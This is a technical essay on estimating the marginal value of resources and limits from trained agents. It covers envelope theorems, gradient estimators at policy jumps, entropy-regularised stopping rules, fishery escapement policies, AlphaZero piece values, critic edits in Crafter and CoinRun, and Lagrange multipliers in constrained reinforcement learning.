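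A finite difference across 0.6 does include the jump, but the slope it gives depends on the step width. From 0.55 to 0.65, the value rises from 0.45 to 0.65, which is 2 per unit of $s$. From 0.59 to 0.61, the value also rises by 0.2, which is 10 per unit. For a smooth function, a narrower step normally gives a better estimate of the slope, but here the estimate grows without limit as the step narrows, because the rise stays at 0.2.

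### What the general envelope theorem guarantees

The textbook envelope argument sets the derivative with respect to the action to zero, but that derivative doesn't exist when the actions are discrete. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) removes the need for this derivative.

Write $f(a,s)$ for what action $a$ pays in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for the most that any action pays. Pick a state $s_0$ and its best action $a^*$. An agent that kept using $a^*$ in nearby states would earn $f(a^*,s)$, which can never exceed $V(s)$. The gap $V(s) - f(a^*,s)$ is therefore never negative, and it is zero at $s_0$. A function at its minimum has a slope of zero if it has a slope at all, so

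$$V'(s_0) = f_s(a^*, s_0)$$

wherever both sides exist. Nothing in the argument differentiates the policy, and the actions could be names on a list.

The formula doesn't apply at a kink. But if the payoffs vary smoothly enough with the state, kinks do no harm to totals:

$$V(s) = V(0) + \int_0^s f_s(\pi(u), u)\, du$$

For the best policy in the example, the slope is −1 over the lower half of the range and +1 over the upper half. The changes cancel, so the value is 1 at both ends. An analyst can therefore recover every change in value by differentiating with the actions held fixed and then integrating the slopes, even though the policy jumps. *On the Differentiability of the Value Function* (Oyama, 2013) extends the argument to problems with many steps, where concave rewards and an optimal choice that remains available in nearby states also rule out kinks.

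All of this requires the policy to be optimal. For the agent that switches at 0.6, the same sum gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, while the true change from 0 to 1 is 0. The proof fails at the step that requires that no other behaviour earn more than the value function. Just below 0.6, the agent earns about 0.4, but action A, which it uses just above 0.6, would have earned about 0.6.

Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, established exactly when the integral formula holds. Under mild assumptions about the payoffs, it requires a value that doesn't jump (strictly, one that is absolutely continuous) and what he calls the outer first-order condition:

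$$\frac{d}{dm} \int_r^t f(\pi(s+m), s)\, ds\,\Big|_{m=0} = 0 \quad \text{for all } r, t$$

Suppose that in every state in some range, the agent takes the action its policy assigns to a neighbouring state a small distance $m$ away. The condition holds if this causes no gain or loss proportional to $m$. For the agent that switches at 0.6, using the action from the state to the right moves the switch down to $0.6 - m$. On a strip of width $m$, the agent now earns about 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of $0.2m$. The derivative of the gain with respect to $m$ is 0.2, which equals both the size of the jump and the error in the sum.

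A jump in an agent's value at a switching point is therefore evidence that the switch is in the wrong place, and the height of the jump is the rate at which moving the switch would help. The absence of a jump is much weaker evidence that the agent acts optimally, because an agent that takes the worse action everywhere also switches at 0.5, has no jump in its value, and satisfies the formula exactly. Sinander gives a similar example, in which the formula holds for both the best rules and the worst.

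### When chance blurs the jump

In most tasks, tomorrow's action depends on chance as well as on today's resource. Suppose that, for the agent that switches at 0.6, tomorrow's state equals today's $s$ plus a random amount distributed uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. From $s = 0.6$, tomorrow's state is between 0.5 and 0.7. Increasing $s$ slightly removes states near 0.5, where the agent earns 0.5, and adds states near 0.7, where it earns 0.7. The expected return is therefore differentiable at $s = 0.6$, with slope (0.7 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1.

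Automatic differentiation of simulated runs gets this wrong, however many runs are used. Half of the runs land below 0.6 and give a derivative of −1, the other half give +1, and the average is 0. This average omits the effect of the jump, which equals the jump's size (0.2) times the probability density at the jump (5).

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies the same failure in robotics, where the outcome jumps depending on whether a ball hits or misses a wall. Its simplest case is a step function, 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, with Gaussian noise added to the input. The function's average over the noise rises smoothly, but the derivative is 0 in every run. Because the variance across runs is also 0, anyone who judges accuracy by the agreement between runs would be certain, wrongly, that the averaged function has a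 slope of 0.

Simulators often replace a jump with a steep ramp, which makes automatic differentiation correct on average, but it can still fail in any batch of realistic size. If the jump at 0.6 is replaced with a ramp 0.001 wide, the ramp's slope is about 200, but only one run in 200 lands on it, so a batch of 100 runs misses it about 61% of the time. Suh and colleagues call this failure "empirical bias".

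Their alternative is the likelihood-ratio estimate, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE, which never differentiates the simulator. It adds Gaussian noise $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and checks whether upward noise goes with higher returns:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s+w)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[(V(s+w) - b)\,w\big]$$

Here $b$ is any fixed number, and a good choice reduces the variance of the estimate. (Suh and colleagues perturb a policy's actions to train it, but the formula works equally well for a resource in the state.) The estimate is unbiased even if $V$ jumps, but it is noisy. At $s = 0.6$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes about 34,000 samples.

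A later study tries to get the best of both. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, propose a test that decides when to distrust automatic differentiation. In a smooth region, returns that vary a lot must come with slopes that vary too. If the slopes vary too little to account for the returns, the test infers a jump and falls back on the likelihood-ratio estimate. The worked example shows the test separating jumps from kinks. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the strictness that Onoda and colleagues use, the slopes around 0.6 have a variance of 1, but the scatter in the returns calls for at least 1.9, so the test detects the jump. Around the best policy's kink at 0.5 the variance is again 1, the test calls for only 0.5, and it correctly lets automatic differentiation stand. (These figures leave out the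 allowance the test makes for sampling error.)

On standard robotics tasks, though, Onoda and colleagues got strong results by controlling variance at each time step, without looking for jumps, and they conclude that this bias hardly matters there. Their finding is less reassuring for estimating shadow prices, because training can succeed with gradients that are wrong in places, as long as the policy improves, whereas an analyst who reports a marginal value needs that particular slope to be right.

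### What each remedy measures

The numbers below all describe the same agent, which switches at 0.6, at the same point.

| Method at $s = 0.6$ | Result | Quantity it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | −1 just below, +1 just above | Worth per unit while the action stays the same |
| Difference from 0.55 to 0.65 | 2 | Average worth per unit over that range |
| Difference from 0.59 to 0.61 | 10 | Average worth per unit over that range |
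| Likelihood ratio, noise of 0.1 | 0.80 | Slope of the value averaged over that noise |
| Likelihood ratio, noise of 0.01 | 8.0 | Slope of the value averaged over that noise |

These results are all valid, but they measure different quantities. The likelihood-ratio estimate is unbiased for the slope of a smoothed value function. The choice of $\sigma$ determines the amount of smoothing, so calling 0.80 "the" shadow price would hide its dependence on that choice.

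One-sided differences, computed separately for a step up and a step down, work well at kinks. At the best policy's kink, they give +1, the true price of a small gain, and −1, the true slope on the side of a small loss. At a jump, only one of the two is correct. If the agent takes A at exactly 0.6, a step up of 0.01 gives a slope of 1, but a step down of 0.01 crosses the jump and gives 19.

Averaging over a stated range is the safest remedy, provided the question determines the range. If a supplier delivers the resource in lots of 0.1, a lot is worth 0.2 to an agent at 0.55, and the analyst does not need a slope. When there is no natural lot size, the analyst can narrow down the state where the action changes, then report the slopes on either side and the height of the jump separately.

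### Policies that randomise

Many agents don't switch abruptly. They take A with a probability that rises gradually with $s$. Suppose the agent's switch at 0.6 is a logistic curve with temperature $\tau$:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-0.6)/\tau}}$$

Its value is $V(s) = p\,s + (1-p)(1-s)$, and the slope is

$$V'(s) = (2p - 1) + p'(s)\,(2s - 1)$$

The term $2p-1$ averages the slopes of the two actions, and the rest comes from the change in the policy. At 0.6 the agent takes each action half the time, so the average is 0. The logistic curve has a slope of $1/(4\tau)$ there, and A pays 0.2 more than B, so

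$$V'(0.6) = \frac{0.2}{4\tau} = \frac{0.05}{\tau}$$

A temperature of 0.1 gives a marginal value of 0.5, a temperature of 0.01 gives 5, and a temperature of 0.001 gives 50. The expected return at 0.6 is 0.5 at all three temperatures.

These are real own-policy marginal values. An agent that acts with a temperature of 0.01 gains about 5 per unit of $s$ over a very short range around 0.6. But the number mostly measures the agent's randomness. If engineers randomise the policy during training and switch the randomness off for deployment, the slope at 0.6 no longer exists, although the agent still prefers the same action in every state.

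The dependence on temperature arises because the agent switches between A and B at the wrong point. If the logistic curve is centred on 0.5 instead, A and B have the same payoff at the centre, so the policy term disappears and the slope there is 0 at every temperature. A shadow price that changes sharply with temperature therefore suggests that the agent is switching at the wrong point.

(The $\tau$ in the formula is in units of $s$. Temperatures usually divide a difference between the values of two actions. That difference, $2s-1$, rises twice as fast as $s$, so a temperature of $T$ in units of reward corresponds to $\tau = T/2$. An agent of this kind switches at 0.6 if it overestimates B by 0.2.)

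Entropy regularisation trains an agent to randomise by adding a bonus to the reward that grows as the agent spreads its probabilities more evenly. The bonus has weight $T$. The best policy for reward plus bonus is a logistic curve centred on 0.5. Milgrom and Segal's theorem applies to the combined value but not to the reward alone, because this policy is optimal only for the combined objective. The slope of the combined value is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of taking A. With $T = 0.1$ and $s = 0.55$, $p$ is 0.73. The marginal value of $s$ is then 0.46 if the bonus counts, 0.86 if only the reward counts, and 1 for an agent that never randomises. A critic trained on returns that include the bonus would have a slope of 0.46.

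### A stopping rule with the edge taken off

A firm whose profits rise and fall with a market indicator $X$ may leave the market once, for a lump sum $\kappa$. Economists call this right to make an irreversible decision later a real option. The best rule is to leave as soon as $X$ falls to a threshold $b^*$. Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models*, point out that gradient-based learning algorithms can't be applied directly to this stop-or-continue choice, so they smooth it with entropy regularisation.

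Even without smoothing, this problem differs from the switching example. The indicator moves continuously and fluctuates constantly, so a firm just above its threshold will almost certainly reach it within moments. The firm's value there must be close to $\kappa$, whether or not the threshold is well placed, so the value never jumps. A badly placed threshold instead causes a kink in the value function.

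In the numerical test of Dianetti and colleagues, profit is $\sqrt{X}$, the lump sum is 5, the discount rate is 0.5, and the indicator's growth rate and volatility are both 0.2. The best threshold is 3.76, where the slope of the value is 0 on both sides, a property known as smooth fit. A firm that waits until 3 to leave has a slope of 0 below its threshold and about −2.0 just above it, because a slightly better market keeps it longer in a business it should have left. A firm that leaves at 4.5 has a slope of about +1.2 just above its threshold. The sign of the kink therefore shows whether the firm leaves too late or too early.

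Dianetti and colleagues prove that, without a bonus, randomising brings the firm nothing and the sharp threshold is the only optimal rule. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, the firm leaves gradually. Each time $X$ reaches a new low, the probability that the firm is still in business, $y$, falls a little further. The level $b$ at which it has fallen to $y$ satisfies

$$H(b) + \frac{b\,H'(b)}{-\alpha} = \kappa + \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,(1 + \ln y)$$

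where $H(b)$ is the expected discounted profit of a firm that never leaves, $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\alpha$ is a negative constant that depends on $\rho$ and on how $X$ moves. The left side increases with $b$. Solving the equation with the same test values gives the following levels.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Exits begin | Half have left | 63% have left | 90% have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
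| 0.1 | 4.07 | 3.85 | 3.76 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 3.79 | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.72 |

Dianetti and colleagues prove that all the levels converge on $b^*$ as $\lambda$ goes to 0. The 63% column doesn't change with $\lambda$, because the term with $\lambda$ is 0 when $y = 1/e$. At the old threshold, the firm has therefore left with probability $1 - 1/e$, whatever the weight. An analyst who knew the form of the bonus could use this to recover the sharp threshold from a heavily randomised policy. Assuming that the threshold lies where half the firms have left would give 3.85 instead of 3.76 at a weight of 0.1. The halfway point was the right one to use for the logistic switch, so the correct reading depends on the kind of randomness.

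### Fisheries that leave a fixed stock

A constant-escapement policy allows no harvest while the fish stock is below a fixed level and harvests all of the excess above it. The fish left in the water are called the escapement. The catch is continuous at that level, but its derivative with respect to the stock jumps from zero to one.

In a small fishery model, a stock $e$ left in the sea this year grows to $e + 0.5\,e(1-e)$ by next year, each unit of catch earns 1, and earnings are discounted by a factor of 1/1.1 per year. The policy catches all stock above a fixed level. An extra unit of stock above that level is caught immediately and is worth 1. An extra unit below it stays in the sea and adds $1 + 0.5(1-2e)$ units to next year's catch, which are worth $\big(1 + 0.5(1-2e)\big)/1.1$ after discounting. The two values are equal at $e = 0.4$, which is the best level.

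| Level left in the sea | Worth of a unit just below the level | Worth of a unit just above it | Return from a stock of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 (best) | 1 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.35 |

At the best level, the value function has a single slope even though the harvest rule has a corner. This fits a result in Border (2015), *Classical Envelope Theorem*, that a continuous optimal choice is enough to give the value function a continuous slope. At any other level there are two prices. A manager who leaves 0.5 acts as if the last unit left behind were worth 1, the price it would fetch if harvested, but it brings in only 0.91. Above the level, every manager's marginal value is 1, so measurements there cannot show whether the level is right.

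Trained agents do learn such rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a simulated fishery whose best policy is a constant escapement of 0.5. Without a model of how the fish reproduce, the agent learned to stop all harvest when the stock was below that level and, when the stock was above it, to leave somewhat more fish than the optimum. Over 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from the best possible.

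Similarly, in the small model, leaving 0.45 instead of 0.4 reduces the return by less than 1% but makes the two prices differ by nearly 5%. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also found that the agent differed most from the best policy at large stock sizes, which the simulations seldom reached. A marginal value calculated at those sizes would reflect behaviour that training had hardly shaped.

In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a series of simulated fisheries. With one species, the agent recovered constant escapement. With three interacting species, two of them fished, the agent outperformed both the best constant escapement and the best constant rate of fishing. The researchers describe the learned policy as a constant-escapement rule whose level depends on the stocks of the other species.

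This affects the price of those other species. Suppose the manager leaves 0.5 when it should leave 0.4, and one more unit of a second species raises the amount it leaves this year by 0.2. The manager then gives up 0.2 of catch now for 0.18 of extra discounted catch later. This loss of 0.02 belongs in the second species' marginal value, and it arises whenever the manager is fishing, not just at the corner.

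Managers don't see the stock exactly, and the error in their surveys can determine how much smoothing is appropriate. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, simulated walleye lakes in Alberta in which each survey has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. One family of rules they tested allows no fishing below one level of surveyed stock, raises the fishing rate in a straight line up to a second level, and holds it constant after that, so it has corners but no jumps. Even a rule that closed a lake abruptly whenever the survey fell below 10 kilograms per hectare would, averaged over survey errors, respond gradually to the true stock. At a true 10 the lake would close in half of all years, and at a true 12 in about one year in twenty. Since this noise is part of the fishery, averaging over it gives the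 own-policy marginal value of the fish without the need to choose a $\sigma$.

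## Resource values read from a critic

A critic's estimate of a resource is easiest to judge when people already have their own values to compare it with. Chess players have published values for the pieces since the 18th century. The best-known attempts to recover such values from a trained agent are two studies, from 2020 and 2021, of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both studies fitted a formula to many positions and took the piece values from the formula's weights, rather than changing one position and observing how the output changed. The 2020 study did not use the critic's output.

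### Piece values from game results

For any position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each move and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that forecasts the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The value head, the part of the network that produces $v$, is AlphaZero's critic.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and on nine variants, each with a small change to the rules. They wanted piece values to help people who were new to the variants. For each rule set they used 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about a second a move. (One passage of the paper has 10,000 positions instead of 10,000 games.) In each position they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move had than the opponent. They then fitted

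$$g(s) = \tanh\left(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q\right)$$

to the final result $z$ of the game. Each $d$ is a difference in piece counts, and the fit chooses the weights $w$ that make the average of $(z - g)^2$ as small as possible. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives values in pawns.

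| Rule set | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may step back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The classical values are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. When pawns can step sideways, every other piece is worth between 38% and 47% fewer pawns. The other pieces move as before, so the pawn, the unit of measurement, has probably become more valuable. AlphaZero's play fits these numbers. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that it often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns under this rule.

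The regression predicts game results and does not use $v$. The network affects the regression's weights only through the moves it chose, so the table describes how material correlated with winning in AlphaZero's games against itself. The same method works without any network. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pav ran a similar regression in 2025 on a large sample of online games. Tomašev and colleagues warn against taking the table as a gold standard, partly because AlphaZero's games are less varied than human ones and tend to run longer.

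### Piece values from the value head

In the later study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did use the critic. They fitted the same kind of formula to $v$ and repeated the fit on copies of the network saved at different points in its million training steps. They used 100,000 positions from human games and kept only those in which at least one piece count differed between the two sides. Since the positions stayed the same, any change in the formula's weights came from a change in the network.

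The weights settled close to the conventional piece values after about 128,000 steps, though much of the learning happened earlier. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at 100 games between the versions from 16,000 and 32,000 steps before he had seen the regressions. He judged that the earlier version understood material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, while the later one understood it well. In a second regression, McGrath and colleagues replaced the piece counts with broader scores from the chess engine Stockfish. Material predicted $v$ from 16,000 steps on, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000.

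Unlike the 2020 weights, these weights describe the critic, but they also depend on the analyst's choices. McGrath and colleagues minimised the average absolute error because minimising the squared error, as the 2020 study had done, gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They also caution that their methods find correlations, so a feature may predict the network's output without being part of what the network computes.

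### What a regression weight averages over

The three-day seller shows how far a weight can be from a marginal value, even when the critic is perfect. Suppose the seller starts with two units and follows the best policy, and an analyst records the stock and the critic's output every morning over many runs. The output averages 1.14 on mornings with two units and 0.56 on mornings with one, so a regression on stock alone gives a weight of 0.58 for the second unit.

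The second unit is never worth that much. Even with three days left, it adds only 0.5. The weight is too high because the seller mostly holds two units early on, when it also has more days in which to sell, so the weight on stock includes some of the value of the extra time. Adding the number of days left to the regression brings the weight down to 0.39. For chess, nobody has a complete list of what tends to come with an extra rook. A player who is a rook ahead may also have the safer king, which would make the rook's weight too high. But players also sacrifice rooks to get an attack, and the attack partly makes up for the missing rook, which would make the weight too low.

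A weight that is right on average can be far off in a given position. In one variant from the 2020 study, players can capture their own pieces, and the fitted value of a queen is 9.42 pawns. But in about 1% of these self-captures AlphaZero took its own queen, mostly for no reason and in positions it was winning anyway. Training gave it no incentive to win quickly, so a win without the queen scored as much as a win with it. The queen's own-policy marginal value in those positions was presumably close to zero.

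### Deleting one piece

A more direct test removes a piece from a position, leaves the rest of the board unchanged, and compares the critic's output before and after. For the seller on the first morning, with a perfect critic, this gives 1.195 − 0.695 = 0.5, the correct value of the second unit at that moment. In chess, it would show how much $v$ depends on a particular rook in a particular position, regardless of what usually accompanies rooks in other positions.

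The test can involve states that never appeared in the critic's training, where its output is an extrapolation. In chess, deleting a piece can also change more than the material on the board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacking piece. Removing the queen would put the king in check, so the test would measure the loss of the shield as well as the loss of the queen. AlphaZero's network also normally receives the last eight board positions as input. If the tester deletes a piece only from the latest position, the piece vanishes without a capture, which never happens in a game.

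Tang and colleagues ran the deletion test with Stockfish 17 instead of AlphaZero. They removed pieces one at a time from more than 500,000 positions in grandmaster games and recorded the change in Stockfish's evaluation, which produced about 12 million piece values. Stockfish searches ahead before it gives an evaluation, so the result accounts for how both sides would adapt to the missing piece. This makes the values closer to optimal marginal values than to the estimates of a critic that evaluates the position without searching.

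| Method, classical chess | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on AlphaZero's results | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Deletion with Stockfish, median | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The two methods roughly agree on knights and bishops but disagree badly on rooks and queens. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's developers tied its evaluations to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who has lost a knight for nothing is probably losing already, so losing a queen instead can't make the result much worse.

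A critic like AlphaZero's would have the same problem, because its output can't go below −1. Suppose the fitted formula has a pawn weight of 0.2 and the classical ratios from the table. Deleting a pawn from a level position then lowers the output by 0.20, deleting a knight lowers it by 0.54, and deleting a queen lowers it by 0.96, which makes a queen worth only 4.8 pawns. The regression avoids this because its weights are inside the tanh, before the curve flattens. Both values are correct, but 9.5 pawns is the queen's worth in the sum that predicts the result, while 4.8 pawns is its worth in the result itself, if the game was level and the player loses only the queen.

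The averages also hide large differences between positions. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict the deletion values, and it gave two black bishops on the same square, in different games, values of about 4.5 and 9.5 pawns. White's pawns blocked the first bishop, while the second had an open diagonal and was helping an attack. (The network's predictions are off by about 0.65 pawns on average.)

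Removing pieces one at a time also ignores how they affect each other's worth, a weakness Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If the seller has two units left on the last day, deleting either one changes nothing, because the seller can sell only one. Each unit therefore seems worthless, yet deleting both lowers the value by 0.5. A method called SHAP, which another 2025 study applied to chess pieces, deals with this by averaging a piece's contribution over the different orders in which pieces could be added. It would give each of the seller's units 0.25, which divides the total fairly but isn't what the seller would lose if one unit disappeared.

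### Editing what a critic sees

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, made the same kind of edit to a trained reinforcement learning agent, changing single items in its critic's input. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. They trained it for 10 billion steps with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method.

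Adding useful items to the inventory generally lowered the critic's predicted return. The researchers started with an empty inventory and added wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, and the predicted return tended to fall with each addition. In a larger test, they took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped the inventories. The late inventory gave the lower predicted return at both moments in 89% of the episodes.

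The critic's price for a pickaxe in Crafter is negative, even though the agent can't make progress without one. This can happen because the critic predicts the reward still to come, and each achievement is rewarded only once. In training, whenever the agent had a pickaxe, it had already collected the reward for making it. The critic has no memory of earlier steps, and Naderi and colleagues conclude that it uses the inventory to measure progress.

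If someone gave the agent a pickaxe, the reward for making one would still be available, so the best policy would gain from the gift, but the trained agent might not. Its actor, like the critic, learned in a world where holding a pickaxe means the reward for making one is gone, so it might never make another. In that case the gift would reduce the agent's return, and the critic's negative estimate would be right for this policy. The critic's output can't show whether this happens, but paired simulations with and without the pickaxe would.

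Other edits gave more intuitive results. Crafter's agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond, and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 96% of the states, the critic's output was highest with both present, so it depended on more than the diamond. They also measured how the output changed when water was in view. In 82% of cases it rose, and rose more for an agent with low health and no water left than for one with plenty of either or both. For cows, which the agent eats, the figure was 83%.

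These percentages measure how often the critic's outputs came in the expected order, so they give less information than a price. A critic could always rank states with more water higher and still overstate water's value tenfold. One test does measure the size of a difference in value. Changing an unripe plant to a ripe one, when the agent was about to eat it, raised the output by 0.65 on average. Eating the first plant earns 1, but the increase should be smaller than that because an unripe plant may ripen later and so has some value too. The states in the diamond and plant tests came only from runs in which the agent was about to succeed, where value is easiest to predict.

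### The coin and the wall

In an earlier experiment on both the critic and the actor, Langosco and colleagues studied their CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. They compared the critic's average output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. By this measure, the critic's estimate of the coin's value was about zero, although the coin gave a reward of 10.

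In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level, so the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did. As with the fuel and time that always ran down together, the critic could not learn from the training data how to divide the credit between the coin and the wall. Its forecasts were good in training even though the value it gave the coin was wrong.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept moving to the right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An actor that sought the states its critic rated highest would have stopped before the wall or come back after passing through. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have taken it to be reaching the wall, and so would have mispredicted what the agent did next.

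When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often in testing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that rare exceptions may not be enough. They consider returns between 0 and 1, with training stopping once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average return. If levels that separate the true goal from a substitute make up no more than 1% of training, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere can meet this criterion. They propose having an adversary choose the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, which makes levels that separate the two goals common for as long as the agent fails them. In their experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralised less than ordinary training, but did not always eliminate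 the problem.

The theorem is about policies, but similar arithmetic applies to critics. An error that appears in only 1% of levels adds little to a critic's average error, so training provides little pressure to correct it. Anyone reading a coin's value from a critic should therefore first check whether coins and walls ever appeared separately in training.

### Whether the agent uses its critic

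AlphaZero and the CoinRun agent use their critics differently, which affects what we can learn from reading them. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, using its move probabilities and the value head's scores for the positions it reaches to decide which to explore next. It then plays the move it has explored most. Changing the value head to score bishops higher would probably make AlphaZero start to avoid exchanging them.

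The link is even more direct in agents with no separate actor, which *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) calls value-based. By contrast, the CoinRun agent's trained actor runs without the critic, so changing the value the critic assigns to a coin would not change the agent's moves. Bista calls this critic a measuring instrument rather than a second agent.

A value read from AlphaZero's critic is evidence about one of the things that determine its moves. The move probabilities also matter, and search can overturn the critic's initial evaluation, for example when the position is halfway through an exchange of queens. The evaluation after the search is closer to what AlphaZero acts on than $v$ alone. For a PPO agent, the critic shows what predicted reward during training, but the actor's choices may favor something else.

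The actor and critic do sometimes agree. In Crafter, 69% of episodes ended when the agent walked into lava. Dying this way carries no penalty, while starving or running out of water loses health, and therefore reward, a little at a time. In nearly all of these cases the agent's food, water or energy was almost gone, and in 72% of them the critic's output just before the last step was negative. The agent acted as if staying alive had negative value, and the critic's output was usually consistent with that. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava. The first agent's actor did not use the critic's output to decide to step into the lava, but both had learned from the same rewards and, in this case, had learned the same thing.

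## Shadow prices of limits from Lagrange multipliers

A fuel level or a fish stock is part of an agent's state, so its marginal value can be read from the value function. Many limits are not part of the state, such as a regulator's cap on a factory's average emissions or an operator's cap on the tokens (word fragments) that a language model reads per question. Algorithms that train agents under such caps usually charge a penalty for each unit of the limited quantity and adjust the penalty until the agent complies. Under the right conditions, the final penalty equals the marginal value of loosening the cap. In practice it can differ greatly from that value, and it is a poor guide to the trained agent.

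### A cap on expected cost

In a constrained decision problem, each action has a cost as well as a reward. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. The task is to find the policy with the highest $J_r(\pi)$ among those with $J_c(\pi) \le q$, where $q$ is the cap. Call the best achievable return $V^*(q)$. The Lagrangian replaces the cap with a charge of $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost above it, and a refund at the same rate below it:

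$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - q\big)$$

A policy within the cap never pays the charge and may get a refund, so its $L$ is at least its return. The highest $L$ over all policies is therefore at least $V^*(q)$, whatever the charge. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the charge that makes this highest $L$ as low as possible. Suppose it comes down exactly to $V^*(q)$. Changing the cap to $q'$ then adds $\lambda^*(q'-q)$ to every policy's score, so

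$$V^*(q') \le V^*(q) + \lambda^*(q' - q)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ that touches the curve of best returns at $q$ and never falls below the curve. If the curve has a slope at $q$, that slope must be $\lambda^*$, so the multiplier is the optimal marginal value of the cap.

Rawat explains why adjusting the multiplier can lower the highest $L$ to the best return possible under the cap, when policies may randomise and some policy stays strictly below the cap. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with early steps counting more. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies obey linear rules, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, a type of problem in which no gap remains between the lowered $L$ and the best return. With one cap, the best policy needs to mix at most two deterministic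 policies.

The same linear programme shows that ordinary state values are Lagrange multipliers too. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, write it with one constraint per state, which balances visits to the state against arrivals. The multiplier on that constraint is the state's value, the rate at which expected return rises as the agent starts there more often.

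### Dirty and clean production

A factory chooses between two methods each day. Dirty production earns 10 and emits 5, while clean production earns 4 and emits 1. A regulator caps average emissions at 3. The best policy uses each method half the time, which earns 7 and emits 3 on average.

Using the dirty method slightly more often adds 6 of reward for every 4 of emissions, so loosening the cap by one unit adds 6/4 = 1.5 of reward. At a charge of 1.5 per unit emitted, dirty production scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and clean production scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The two scores must be equal, because otherwise the best policy would use only one method. This means the multiplier does not determine the policy, since a factory that maximised reward minus 1.5 per unit emitted would score the same whether it emitted 5 every day or complied with the cap.

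| Cap | Share of dirty days | Best average reward | Valid multipliers | Best reward without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 or more | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 7 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 to 1.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At a cap of 5, tightening the limit lowers the best achievable return by 1.5 per unit, while loosening it has no effect. The shadow price therefore depends on the direction of the change, and any multiplier from 0 to 1.5 is valid, though a solver will return only one. At a cap of 1, no policy stays strictly below the limit, and the multiplier has no upper bound.

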